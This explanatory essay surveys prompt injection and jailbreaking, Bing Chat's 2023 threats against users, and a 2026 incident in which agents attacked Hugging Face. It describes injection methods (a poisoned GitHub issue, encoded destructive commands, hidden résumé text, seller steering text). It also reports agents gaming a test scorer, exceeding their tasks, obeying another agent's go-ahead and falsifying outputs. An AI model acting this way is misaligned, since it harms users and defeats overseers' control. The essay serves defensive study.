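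The January 2024 version of NIST's taxonomy of attacks put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. Willison (2024), in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*, called this a misclassification. The security firm Pillar Security, in *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, lists two other widely used references that also class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. One is the 2025 list of top risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The other is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE. Even Greshake and colleagues wrote in their introduction that prompt injection could circumvent content restrictions, which is what most people would call jailbreaking.

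There is some logic in using "prompt injection" to cover jailbreaking too, since both attacks use text crafted to change a model's behaviour and share the same tricks of wording. But the broad usage is less helpful to someone buying protection. Willison warned that a vendor might train a "prompt injection" detector on jailbreaks. Such a product could block a user who asks for a napalm recipe in the form of a grandmother's bedtime story, yet allow an email containing instructions for the assistant to send the latest sales figures to a stranger.

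Sander Schulhoff, who runs the teaching site Learn Prompting and the model-hacking competition HackAPrompt, used to define prompt injection broadly, as tricking a model into doing something bad. He thought of jailbreaking as the special case where the bad thing broke a company's terms of service (Schulhoff, 2024, *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*). When he wrote the competition's paper, he could find no agreed definitions, so he followed what seemed to be the consensus.

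A discussion on X (formerly Twitter) changed Schulhoff's mind. Riley Goodside had posted an attack that used invisible text, and Pliny the Prompter questioned whether it was prompt injection. Willison replied with his distinction between injection and jailbreaking, and Greshake supplied a diagram. In a later version of the post, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024), Schulhoff defines injection as overriding a developer's instructions with untrusted user input, and jailbreaking as getting past a model's safety mechanisms, with no developer instructions involved.

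These definitions are an improvement, but they still have problems. Schulhoff's example of a jailbreak is a user asking ChatGPT how to build a bomb, even though ChatGPT has developer instructions. His definition of injection mentions only user input, so taken literally it leaves out the web pages and emails that make indirect injection dangerous. Willison's definition has the same flaw, although his main example is a hostile email.

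Willison acknowledged that injection and jailbreaking overlap. Developers train some safety rules into a model and write others into the system prompt. A leaked system prompt for DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, included a rule against imitating artists whose last work was less than a hundred years old. A user who gets the model to break that rule has overridden a developer's instruction and obtained forbidden output, so the attack is both an injection and a jailbreak.

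Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, give the most satisfactory account of how the terms relate. They define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's safety training to obtain content that the model learned to refuse. They define injection by its method, in which the attacker's text joins the instructions of an application or a user and overrides them. An attack can therefore meet both definitions or only one. Tricking a translation tool into writing computer code is an injection but usually not a jailbreak. The grandmother story, sent to a model with no system prompt, is a jailbreak but not an injection.

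Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is outside data such as web pages, emails and tool output. Direct injection places the attacker's text in u, and indirect injection places it in d. The model is supposed to follow instructions in s and u and treat d as information.

### Why a refusal misses an ordinary request

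The argument that refusals cannot stop indirect injection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Refusal training teaches a model to judge a request by its content, meaning what the request asks for.
2. Many injected instructions ask for something harmless in content.
3. What makes these instructions wrong is whose they are: the writer has no right to direct the user's assistant.
4. Refusals based on content will therefore miss them.

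The record up to 2023 supports the first premise, which concerns what developers did. In Anthropic's harmlessness training, the adversary was always the user, so the training did not teach the model that an acceptable request might come from the wrong person. Researchers tested models in much the same way. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025) observes that well-known safety evaluations mainly check whether output is safe or toxic, not whether a model keeps to its task when it encounters a hostile instruction.

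Attacks on real products support the second premise. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes one against a coding agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The attacker posted what looked like an ordinary problem report on a public project, and the user asked the agent to deal with it. The report led the agent to read the user's private projects and publish information from them in the public one. Coding agents are meant to read files and publish changes, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests would have little reason to refuse either step.

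Suppose a sales manager tells her AI assistant to email the quarterly report to an address outside the company. The address belongs to her accountant, but the assistant has never seen it before. It finds the report and sends it, as she wanted.

The next morning she asks for a summary of her new mail. One message, from a stranger, contains the same request with a different outside address. The assistant should not send the report, but should mention the request in its summary or perhaps warn her about it. Yet the content of the request is no more harmful than it was the day before, because it asks for the same action on the same file and the assistant knows equally little about both addresses.

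A rule that looks only at a request's content gives the same verdict wherever the request appears. But the assistant should comply when the request is in the user's message and not when it is in outside data, so the rule is wrong in one of the two cases. A stricter rule does not help, because an assistant that refuses to send any document outside the company would protect a report from a stranger but also stop the user from sending it to an accountant.

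Suppose the manager asks the assistant to read a colleague's email and do what it says. The request to forward the report is again in d, but the assistant should now carry it out, because she has authorized it to follow the colleague's instructions. Chang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a document says to send a completed report to an address. The agent should describe that instruction if the user wants a summary, but carry it out if the user wants the document's instructions followed. In another of their examples, an email asks for details of a company's plan to sell shares, which may be a legitimate request or an attack, depending on whether a colleague sent it. The correct response therefore depends on the sender, the user's task and the system's rules, as well as on the words.

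The first premise is too strong. A model receives the whole sequence, including any labels that mark where each part came from, so its decision need not depend on x alone. Developers did later train models to take the source of an instruction into account. The argument counts against training based only on content, which was the usual kind in early 2023, but it does not prove that no training could help.

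Refusing harmful requests and ignoring instructions from strangers are therefore separate properties. A model may refuse every dangerous question and still follow any instruction it reads in a web page. Willison noticed that some people dismissed prompt injection because they disliked safety filters, which can block an innocent question about how to "kill" a program on a server. But even someone who wants a model with no filters doesn't want it to email their passwords to a stranger.

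### What Bing Chat's filters checked

By the time Greshake and colleagues wrote the May version of their paper, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak but obeyed similar text that it read from a web page.

Bing Chat also checked the model's output. If the model began to answer a question about how to make a bomb, for example, the application deleted the answer partway through. But the model stayed in the role the injection had given it when answering the next questions. Greshake and colleagues concluded that Microsoft seemed to filter what the user typed and what the model wrote, without considering what the model read from outside. They could not confirm this because Microsoft had not published its defences.

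This finding supports a narrower claim than the argument about refusals, because it shows a filter in the wrong place. Microsoft could have applied the same filter to web pages, which would probably have stopped some of the injections that used jailbreak wording. It would not have stopped the stranger's request for the quarterly report, because that request contains nothing a jailbreak filter is designed to detect, wherever it appears. Still, the finding suggests that Microsoft designed its input filter to guard only against hostile users.

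### When an injection carries a jailbreak

Refusals do stop some injections that ask for something the assistant's training forbids, such as writing malicious software. For such cases, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats injection and jailbreaking as successive steps. The injection gets the attacker's text into the model's context, and a jailbreak then removes the limit that would have blocked the action. The same injected text may do both, as when Greshake and colleagues put jailbreak wording on a web page to make Bing Chat summarise its sources falsely.

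In a case that Chang and colleagues describe, a refusal made an attack harder but did not prevent it. A user asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to follow the setup instructions in a PDF file, using a feature that lets the model operate a computer. The file contained a destructive command. Claude rejected the command in its plain form, which it could recognise as harmful without knowing who had written it, but carried it out when the attacker had encoded it.

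The objection is therefore correct for some attacks, which is why the second premise uses "many" and not "all". But the attacker chooses the goal, and can often request a copy of a report, a favourable summary or a click on a link in terms that no refusal training covers. Refusals probably protect third parties, who might be harmed by a weapon or malware, more than they protect the user whose assistant has read a malicious email.

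Better resistance to jailbreaks would still be useful. Willison points out that jailbreaking techniques can defeat defences against injection, especially those that use another AI model to detect attacks.

### Hard cases for the definitions

When a victim unknowingly pastes an attacker's instructions into a chatbot, it makes more sense to count the attack as indirect injection, as Greshake and colleagues did, because an outsider is using the assistant against the person it works for. The attacker's text is in the user's message, where direct injections are found. But in Damianakis and Psounis's threat model, a direct injection has the attacker acting as the user, and here the user is the victim.

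Damianakis and Psounis also rank the sources of text by authority, drawing on documents from several AI companies. A user's message has medium authority, while text quoted inside it has none, just as a web page has none. This ranking treats pasted text correctly if the model can tell where the quotation begins, but users don't always mark it.

A user can also knowingly submit a prompt in a language they cannot read because they expect it to be amusing. The user has told the assistant to follow the text, so the instruction would pass a check on where it came from. It still makes sense to call this an injection, because the user agreed to a joke and not to the text's actual instructions.

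Some instructions in outside content are legitimate. A software project might publish a page that tells coding agents which command runs its tests, and the user would want the agent to follow it. According to *AlignSentinel* (2026), existing detectors typically classify any input that contains an instruction as malicious, so many would flag this page as an attack. The paper presents a detector that tries to distinguish instructions that conflict with higher-priority instructions from those that agree with them, and reports fewer false alarms as a result.

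Checking whether an instruction fits the user's task is better than banning all instructions, but an attacker can write one that fits. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a summary of an invoice for $500, and the invoice contains an instruction to report a total of $50. The instruction is relevant to the task, but the user has no reason to let the invoice's sender decide what the summary says. Someone who asks an agent to work on a software project, however, has reason to accept the maintainers' instructions for running the tests. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on how much the user has, in effect, left to its author.

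*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller that steers customers' agents for profit. The seller controls only the content attached to its own product. In that content, it tells the agent to keep the product in focus, connect it to what the agent knows about the user, and offer help with the next step. This goes further than a persuasive product page, which is not an attack. The seller never sees the user's private information, leaves the facts about the product unchanged, and gains no new permissions.

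Wang and colleagues tested this on choices among three options, in areas such as travel and consumer goods, with GPT-5 as the assistant. Six language models, including GPT-5, each played the user. Each condition covered 144 situations (24 kinds of task, two user profiles and three levels of difficulty). Compared with neutral content, the steering text made the simulated users more likely to choose the seller's product in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. The average increases in the three environments were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. Real customers may be harder to persuade than language models, and the researchers say their figures do not measure effects on real people.

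These recommendations can be relevant and accurate, and the user makes the final choice, so they contain almost nothing that a model would be trained to refuse. Wang and colleagues still count the steering as an injection, reasoning that permission to publish content about a product does not include authority to direct someone else's agent. This test can separate telling an agent that a suitcase is light from telling it to keep recommending the suitcase. It may be hard to apply to a page that never gives an order but is worded throughout to sway a model.

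The distinction also leaves out sellers who run the assistant themselves. In 2023, Microsoft was already exploring advertisements inside Bing Chat's answers, which Greshake and colleagues thought could be hard for users to tell from the rest of the answer. An advertisement that the developer inserts is not an injection under any of these definitions, because the developer has authority over the application, but it may leave the user no better off than an injected one would.

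Arvind Narayanan hid a request for the word "cow" in his online biography, giving Bing an instruction from someone its users had not asked to direct it. Under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, this is an injection if it makes the model depart from what the user wanted. Calling it an attack seems excessive, since he was testing a chatbot on a page about himself and the worst outcome was an odd biography. An author might have better reasons to address chatbots, such as asking them to spell a name correctly, and most readers would be happy for their assistant to comply.

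The same technique is deceptive when a job applicant uses it to make a screening model recommend them, because the employer relies on the model for an honest assessment. Willison mentions a demonstration by Daniel Feldman that put hidden text in an image of a résumé. As with the biography, the applicant is writing about themselves in their own document, and neither text needs to contain anything a model would refuse.

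## Model intent and the Bing Chat incidents of February 2023

Someone who hides text in a résumé intends to influence the model that reads it, but nobody seems to have planned for Bing Chat to insult and threaten several of its users in February 2023. On 15 February, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger collected examples in a post on the web forum LessWrong, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, and blamed the model's training. On 23 February, the first version of the paper by Greshake and colleagues described a reply that turned hostile after the chatbot read a user's critical post, and called this an accidental indirect prompt injection.

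### Marvin von Hagen's question

Both explanations appear to fit the case of Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany. In early February he got Bing Chat to reveal its internal rules by posing as an OpenAI developer, and he posted a screenshot on Twitter. Five days later, according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023), he was joking with friends about what AIs probably thought of each of them, and he asked the chatbot what it knew about him. The chatbot replied with some public details of his life, called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality", and ended with a smiley.

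Hubinger's list begins with a tweet about this exchange. My Modern Met reproduces the tweet under von Hagen's name, dated 14 February. Zvi Mowshowitz, who condensed the list in his newsletter *AI #1*, also named von Hagen and wrote that this case could be said to have started it all.

The link to the Greshake paper is weaker. The paper cites a Washington Post report by De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku (2023), *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails*, which opens with von Hagen. But the full text, which the Post also published as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, doesn't mention that the chatbot had read anything he wrote. Futurism quotes more of the exchange, including a complaint that he had "posted some of my secrets on Twitter". That fits the paper's description fairly well, although leaking a set of rules is not quite the same as criticising the chatbot. The two accounts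 probably concern the same incident, but the Post's report does not confirm it.

Von Hagen also seems to have received more than one reply of this kind. The Post quotes the chatbot calling him a threat to its "security and privacy", but in a transcript in Willison (2023), *Bing*, the phrase is "integrity and safety". The tweet on Hubinger's list combines a phrase from the reply in Time with two sentences from Willison's transcript.

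The transcript is useful because readers can trace much of the reply to text in the model's context. Von Hagen gave his name and asked for the chatbot's honest opinion of him. He then asked which was more important, protecting its rules from him or not harming him. The chatbot searched the web for his name and for "Bing Chat" before answering.

Bing Chat probably got his university, his 503 Twitter followers and the fact that he had tweeted about its rules from search results. If the leaked version of the rules is genuine, the statement that they were "confidential and permanent" came from the rules, and the reply also repeats their list of ways to handle harmful requests almost word for word. In the most quoted sentence, that its rules were more important than not harming him, Bing Chat was choosing one of the two options in his question. The sentence reads much less like a spontaneous threat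 alongside that question.

Some of the reply is harder to trace. The chatbot also told von Hagen that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first", and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. Neither the question nor the leaked rules contains anything like this. Perhaps one of the web pages did, but the transcript shows only the chatbot's searches, not the results.

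### A failure of training

Hubinger was surprised at how bad Microsoft and OpenAI's fine-tuning (further training) appeared to be. Many of the failures seemed new, or worse than anything he had seen from ChatGPT, and he didn't know why. He relied on screenshots and couldn't be certain they were all real, though he thought the repetitive style would be hard for a person to fake.

Hubinger also raised what he called "the scary hypothesis", that Bing Chat might have run on a newer or larger model than ChatGPT and that failures of this kind might be harder to remove from larger models. Microsoft had described Bing Chat as more powerful than ChatGPT. For the second possibility, Hubinger pointed to some evidence in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 paper he had co-written.

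The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If Microsoft did too little fine-tuning, it could do more. But if larger models are harder to correct, more of the same training might not be enough for Bing Chat's successors, and developers would need better methods before releasing them. Researchers could test this by giving models of several sizes the same fine-tuning, putting them through the same conversations, and counting the hostile replies. Comparing Bing Chat with ChatGPT can't settle the question. Hubinger was right that Bing Chat used a newer model, GPT-4, but its fine-tuning may also have differed.

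The best evidence for a failure of training comes from conversations in which the chatbot had no hostile or critical text to read. In one, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film wasn't out yet because it was still 2022, and suggested that a virus might be why the user's phone showed a different year. After several more exchanges, it told the user "You have not been a good user" and asked for an apology. In another conversation, the chatbot responded with a long lament about its lost memories after a user pointed out that it could not remember earlier sessions.

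Willison suspected that Microsoft might not have used RLHF, and had instead given a new OpenAI model a page of written rules. One rule was that replies should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", which he thought might explain much of Bing's behavior. This explanation still concerns training, but it is less frightening than Hubinger's hypothesis about larger models.

### Something the chatbot had read

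Greshake and colleagues attributed the chatbot's hostility to the text it retrieved. The transcript gives their reading some support, since the chatbot searched for von Hagen and mentioned his tweet. A proper test would repeat the question with web search turned off, or with the tweet removed from the results. If the hostility disappeared, the tweet would be the likely cause. Von Hagen's friends could have provided a rough comparison by asking the same question about themselves, but Time doesn't report that any of them did.

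In one other suggestive case, someone gave Bing Chat a link to Willison's post about its behaviour. The chatbot dismissed the post as fiction and accused Willison of making up the conversation. Here, too, a page that described the chatbot unfavourably led to a defensive answer, though the chatbot did not threaten the person who supplied the link.

Even if the tweet set off the reply to von Hagen, "injection" is an awkward word for it. An injection contains instructions, and nobody has shown that his tweet contained any addressed to a chatbot. There was also no attacker, since von Hagen both wrote the tweet and received the threat. If the search results showed that he had extracted the chatbot's rules, the model used those results as information, as a search assistant should, but then responded badly. Retrieval may well explain why the reply was hostile to von Hagen in particular, but it doesn't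 explain why a search engine would produce threats at all.

The May version of the paper was more careful, stating that retrieved data could "accidentally elicit unwanted behaviors", including hostility, without calling this an injection. In a separate passage on language-model safety, it listed Bing Chat's unsettling outputs among incidents that occurred "without any adversarial prompting".

Under the first version, the remedy is to control what reaches the model, for example by screening search results or preventing the chatbot from looking up its own users. This might have spared von Hagen, but it would not have helped the person who wanted to see *Avatar*.

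### Acting out a story

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, offered a third explanation in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, guessing that the chatbot was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before". He thought this was more likely than the chatbot having developed its own goals through trial-and-error training, a possibility that worried him more in general. Language models learn from text that includes a lot of fiction about computers turning on people. A commenter on *Sydney aka Bing found out I tweeted her rules and is pissed*, which appears to be von Hagen's own LessWrong post, also attributed the reply to patterns from science fiction.

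This explanation can include parts of the other two. The search results and the question gave the model a character who had hacked an AI and was asking whether it would harm him. A model that continues text could easily continue this as a thriller. Fine-tuning is supposed to keep an assistant polite even when the conversation resembles a thriller. Karnofsky thought Bing Chat might have received less of this training than ChatGPT. If so, the problem might be easy to fix.

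Researchers could also test the story explanation by presenting the same facts in the search results differently, say as a dry list of security bugs in which von Hagen appears as a helpful tester. If the model was following a familiar plot, its tone should change with the presentation. A model with a stable aim of protecting its rules would be more likely to treat him as a threat in both versions.

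Karnofsky did not find his own explanation entirely reassuring, noting that acting out a story could be dangerous too. He was most disturbed that there was no clear explanation of the chatbot's behaviour, even though companies were racing to build more powerful systems in the same way. He expected Bing Chat to become less strange over time and warned that this might falsely reassure people.

His point about ignorance applies to all three diagnoses. Karnofsky had no access to Bing Chat and worked from tweets and articles, Hubinger worked from screenshots, and Greshake and colleagues did not yet have access when they released the first version of their paper. None of them had run experiments that could have distinguished between the explanations.

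By 17 February 2023, according to Willison, Microsoft had limited Bing Chat users to 50 messages a day and five exchanges per conversation, and the chatbot declined to talk about itself. Microsoft had found that the chatbot tended to go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions. Willison suggested that in long conversations the original rules might have dropped out of the context window. The chatbot's angry replies also stayed in the context and may have encouraged more of them.

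The limit on conversation length would probably not have prevented the reply to von Hagen, which seems to have come at the very start of a conversation, but the ban on discussing Bing might have. Both measures restricted what people could do with the application without correcting whatever was wrong with the model, and they worked reasonably well as a stopgap.

### One word, two meanings

The security researchers in this dispute also spoke of alignment, but they meant something different by it than Hubinger did. The abstract of the first Greshake paper refers to ways to "misalign" language models through prompt injection. There, misalignment is something an attacker does to a model while it is running, and it ends when the conversation does. To Hubinger, Bing Chat was already misaligned before a conversation began, because of how its developers had trained it.

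The May abstract dropped "misalign" and described attackers who override an application's instructions and controls. This wording is clearer because it leaves open whether anything is wrong with the model's aims. But the May version still raised some of the same concerns as Hubinger. It cited the same 2022 paper he had relied on, as evidence that some behaviours get worse in models trained with RLHF, and so a reason to doubt that such training would stop attacks.

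Greshake and colleagues probably had von Hagen's experience in mind when they wrote of an accidental injection. Von Hagen saw it as a warning, and told Time he hoped it would draw attention to aligning AI with human values. He had himself used a prompt injection to get Bing Chat's rules.

### Why security specialists can set intent aside

Suppose an email assistant has exactly the aims its user would want. It receives a message, apparently from her doctor, asking for a list of her medicines before an operation that afternoon. Its aim of protecting her health gives it a strong reason to send the list at once. If the message is really from a stranger, the assistant discloses her private medical information because it tried to help her and relied on a false claim.

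The assistant is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, which had no aims. An outsider can misuse a deputy with good aims, bad aims or none, as long as it acts on text whose origin it cannot check. The mock assistant that forwarded the attacker's email told its user that it had done so, which a system working against her would be unlikely to do.

Making a model more capable and more obedient doesn't necessarily protect it from indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues considered the objection that models of early 2023 often lost track of an attacker's more complicated instructions. They replied that this would hinder attacks less over time, because larger models with longer context windows would follow instructions better.

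Intent is also hard to establish, which is another reason to set it aside. A company can check which files its assistant can open, but nobody outside Microsoft, and perhaps nobody inside it, could check what Bing Chat was aiming at in February 2023, or whether it had any aims. A defence that works only if the model has good aims therefore depends on something the defender cannot verify.

Security specialists prefer protections that work regardless of the model's aims. If an application requires the user's approval before it sends medical information to a new address, a stranger won't get that information automatically, whether the assistant is trying to help, follow instructions or cause harm.

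This is a good argument for putting protection outside the model, since good aims are not sufficient, but the model's aims still matter. An assistant that can write only to approved addresses can still send a false or cruel message to one of them. To be useful, it needs some permissions that it could also use to do harm, and within those permissions the user has to rely on how the model tends to behave.

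### Harm with no outsider

The argument also depends on the danger coming from a third party. No third party was involved in the *Avatar* conversation or in many of the other hostile exchanges. Their consequences were limited mainly because Bing Chat could do little except talk. Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a recording of Bing Chat telling him that it could blackmail, hack and expose him, and then deleting the messages. Von Hagen told *Time* that he did not feel at risk, because the tool's capabilities were limited.

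By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were far more capable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

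OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". No outside attacker had planted an instruction to attack Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents that May in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

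The causes OpenAI identified were mostly in training and evaluation. Training had rewarded some earlier cheating, and the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A filter for hostile web pages would not have removed either cause.

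Text from other agents did play some part. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from one another. In one case, an agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. This resembles an indirect injection, because the second agent had no authority to give the order. But that agent was also OpenAI's, so the influence traces back to other models rather than to a human attacker.

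The agents also didn't have to be malicious for the incident to happen. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They put most of their effort into getting a passing score, which is a fairly ordinary aim for a system trained by rewards, and that was enough to produce an attack on another company.

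### The model as an insider

Someone defending the security framing can reply that computer security also covers insiders, such as employees and contractors who misuse their legitimate access. An organisation can limit each person's access to what the job requires, demand a second person's approval for dangerous actions, and keep records that insiders cannot alter. It can apply the same controls to an AI agent without deciding whether the agent has intentions in the way a dishonest employee does.

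This is a strong reply as far as containment goes. If OpenAI's isolation had held, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever they were trying to achieve. OpenAI's response included several containment measures, such as more isolated test environments and tighter restrictions on internet access.

But this reply still makes the model's aims relevant. In an insider threat model, the model is itself a possible attacker, rather than a deputy tricked by an outsider as in the threat model of 2023. The defender therefore has to ask what the model might try to do, how hard it would try and under what conditions. Alignment researchers had been asking these questions about models' dispositions all along. In line with this, OpenAI not only strengthened its security but also set stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's development and invested in monitoring its agents' written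 reasoning.

The comparison with employees also makes the problem look more manageable than it is. A second person's approval is useful because two employees are unlikely to share the same dishonest plan, but two copies of one model have the same training and may well make the same bad decision. In July 2026, hundreds of agents joined the same attack. Records are also less dependable when the insider is skilled at tampering with them. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts in the investigators' dataset contained deliberately falsified outputs, though all the examples they saw were tests that were easy to notice.

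## Whether a model can tell data from instructions

Controls on an agent would matter less if its model could reliably tell which text to obey. Greshake and colleagues doubted that it could. They argued that once an application retrieves outside text, processing that text is analogous to executing arbitrary code, meaning any program an attacker chooses to write. Other researchers had already compared language models to computers that run programs written in ordinary language, and the 2023 paper extended the comparison to programs written by third parties.

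The argument depends on three claims: text can direct a model much as a program directs a computer, applications give the model untrusted text along with their own instructions, and nothing inside the model reliably separates the two. The second claim is the least controversial because it describes how developers build applications.

### How far text resembles code

The attacks on Bing Chat showed that a few sentences on a web page could change what the chatbot did for a whole session. But a model may ignore an injected instruction or carry it out badly, whereas a processor carries out every valid instruction exactly as written. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 560 test attacks on simulated agents. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded 37.8 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.9 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5.

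Injected text can also do only what the application's tools allow. Comparing it to "arbitrary code" therefore exaggerates how reliably it works and, in many applications, how much it can do. Treating it as arbitrary code is still sound advice for a developer, because an attacker can try many wordings on many victims and the developer has to plan for the attempts that succeed.

### SQL injection and its cure

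If injected text is like code, the obvious hope is that an old cure for injected code will work again. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a library's website lets readers search by author and builds each command by inserting whatever the reader types:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'`

The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. A reader looking for Flann O'Brien types "O'Brien", and the website produces:

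`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Brien'`

The database takes the apostrophe as the end of the name, treats "Brien" as part of the command, and reports an error. The reader meant no harm, but an attacker could choose the characters after the apostrophe so that they formed a working command, and might then read or change the whole database.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The website sends the command with a placeholder, `SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`, and sends the name separately. The database works out the command's structure first, then only compares the name with the entries in its author column, so nothing in the name can become a command.

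This works because the database doesn't have to interpret the name, whereas a model has to interpret a document to summarise it. A developer can write "Summarise the following document: ?" and send the document separately, but the same network still has to process both the request and the document. The model has no earlier stage that fixes the task and limits the document to supplying material for it.

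The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now warns against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published on 8 December 2025, David C wrote that many people with experience of web security assumed the two problems were alike. They may therefore expect an equally complete fix, and a company that thinks it has one may connect a model to systems it would otherwise have kept separate.

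David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued that a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the "next token". Developers try to impose the distinction through training and filters, but the underlying technology lacks it, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed. David C suggested treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, as Hardy proposed to do with capabilities, but with a model they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

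David C feared that prompt injection would follow the same pattern as SQL injection as companies add language models to most of their software. By the time SQL injection attacks peaked, around 2010, many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

The remark about the next token shows that nothing in a model's design enforces a boundary between data and instructions, but a model may still learn one. A model that summarises a recipe without trying to follow its steps is already making the distinction. The post's cautious conclusion that there may never be a complete cure is better supported than its claim that data and instructions don't exist inside a model.

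### An attempt to prove it impossible

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to prove this conclusion as a theorem. They compare prompt injection with the buffer overflow, an older attack. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory, so an attacker can sometimes write data that the computer runs as a program. Engineers took about three decades to contain the problem, using measures such as areas of memory from which the processor cannot run programs.

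Part of their proof concerns whether anyone could work out, from a model's internal representation of some text, if the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, for example, even the best guess would be wrong 1 per cent of the time.

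The overlap is easy to prove for single tokens, because a word such as "write" starts out as the same vector whoever wrote it. But a model's actions depend on deeper representations that also reflect context, and Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap exists there too. This assumption is plausible, but it is most of what a sceptic would dispute.

Their argument about training is stronger. The same request can be written in endlessly many ways, including in other languages and encodings, and no finite amount of training can make certain that a model will treat them all alike. This supports their conclusion that a model of this kind can't guarantee perfect protection, but it doesn't show how often protection will fail.

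Their definition of protection is also narrow, because it requires only that a model's decisions about tools, refusals and memory stay the same when nothing but the encoding of the untrusted text changes. An assistant would satisfy it even if it forwarded its user's files to any stranger who asked, provided it did so in every language and encoding. The theorem also does not cover applications in which separate software decides what the model may do.

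### A score for separation

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to measure how often models confuse instructions and data. Two of the researchers, Sahar Abdelnabi and Mario Fritz, had also worked on the 2023 injection paper.

They describe a model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Its output is a probability distribution over possible replies. The test uses a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a short extra instruction. The researchers compare what happens when the probe is in the data with what happens when it is in the instructions:

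sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ].

Here "+" joins two pieces of text, D measures how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs into one text would receive s + x + d both times, reply the same way, and score 0. The score rises as the model's replies depend more on where the probe is placed.

Nobody can calculate this directly, because a model has too many possible replies. The researchers therefore paired each probe with a witness, a word that should appear in the reply if the model answers the probe and should almost never appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a disappointing product launch. The probe asks what a group of crows is called, and the witness is "murder". If the reply contains that word, the model has almost certainly answered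 the probe.

The practical score is the fraction of probes that the model ignores when they are in the data, counting only probes that it obeys when they are in the instructions.

Suppose a model follows 160 of a test's 250 probes when they are given as instructions. When those 160 appear in the data instead, it follows 120 and ignores 40, so its separation score is 40/160, or 25 per cent. The other 90 probes are excluded because a model gets no credit for ignoring a probe it can't answer. A second measure, utility, is the share of all probes the model follows when they are given as instructions, here 160/250, or 64 per cent.

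The researchers tested nine models on 9,160 examples, putting the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. They then tried to improve the scores, first by choosing the best of several prompts that told the model which part was data, and then by further training.

| Model | Separation, plain | Separation, best prompt | Separation, further training | Utility, plain | Utility, further training |
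|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | not tested | 83.3% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | not tested | 79.2% | not tested |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 30.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.9% | 56.9% | 96.4% | 46.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| Zephyr 7B | 30.0% | 36.3% | 96.1% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
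| Starling 7B | 14.0% | 39.5% | 95.5% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
| Phi-3 mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 69.2% |

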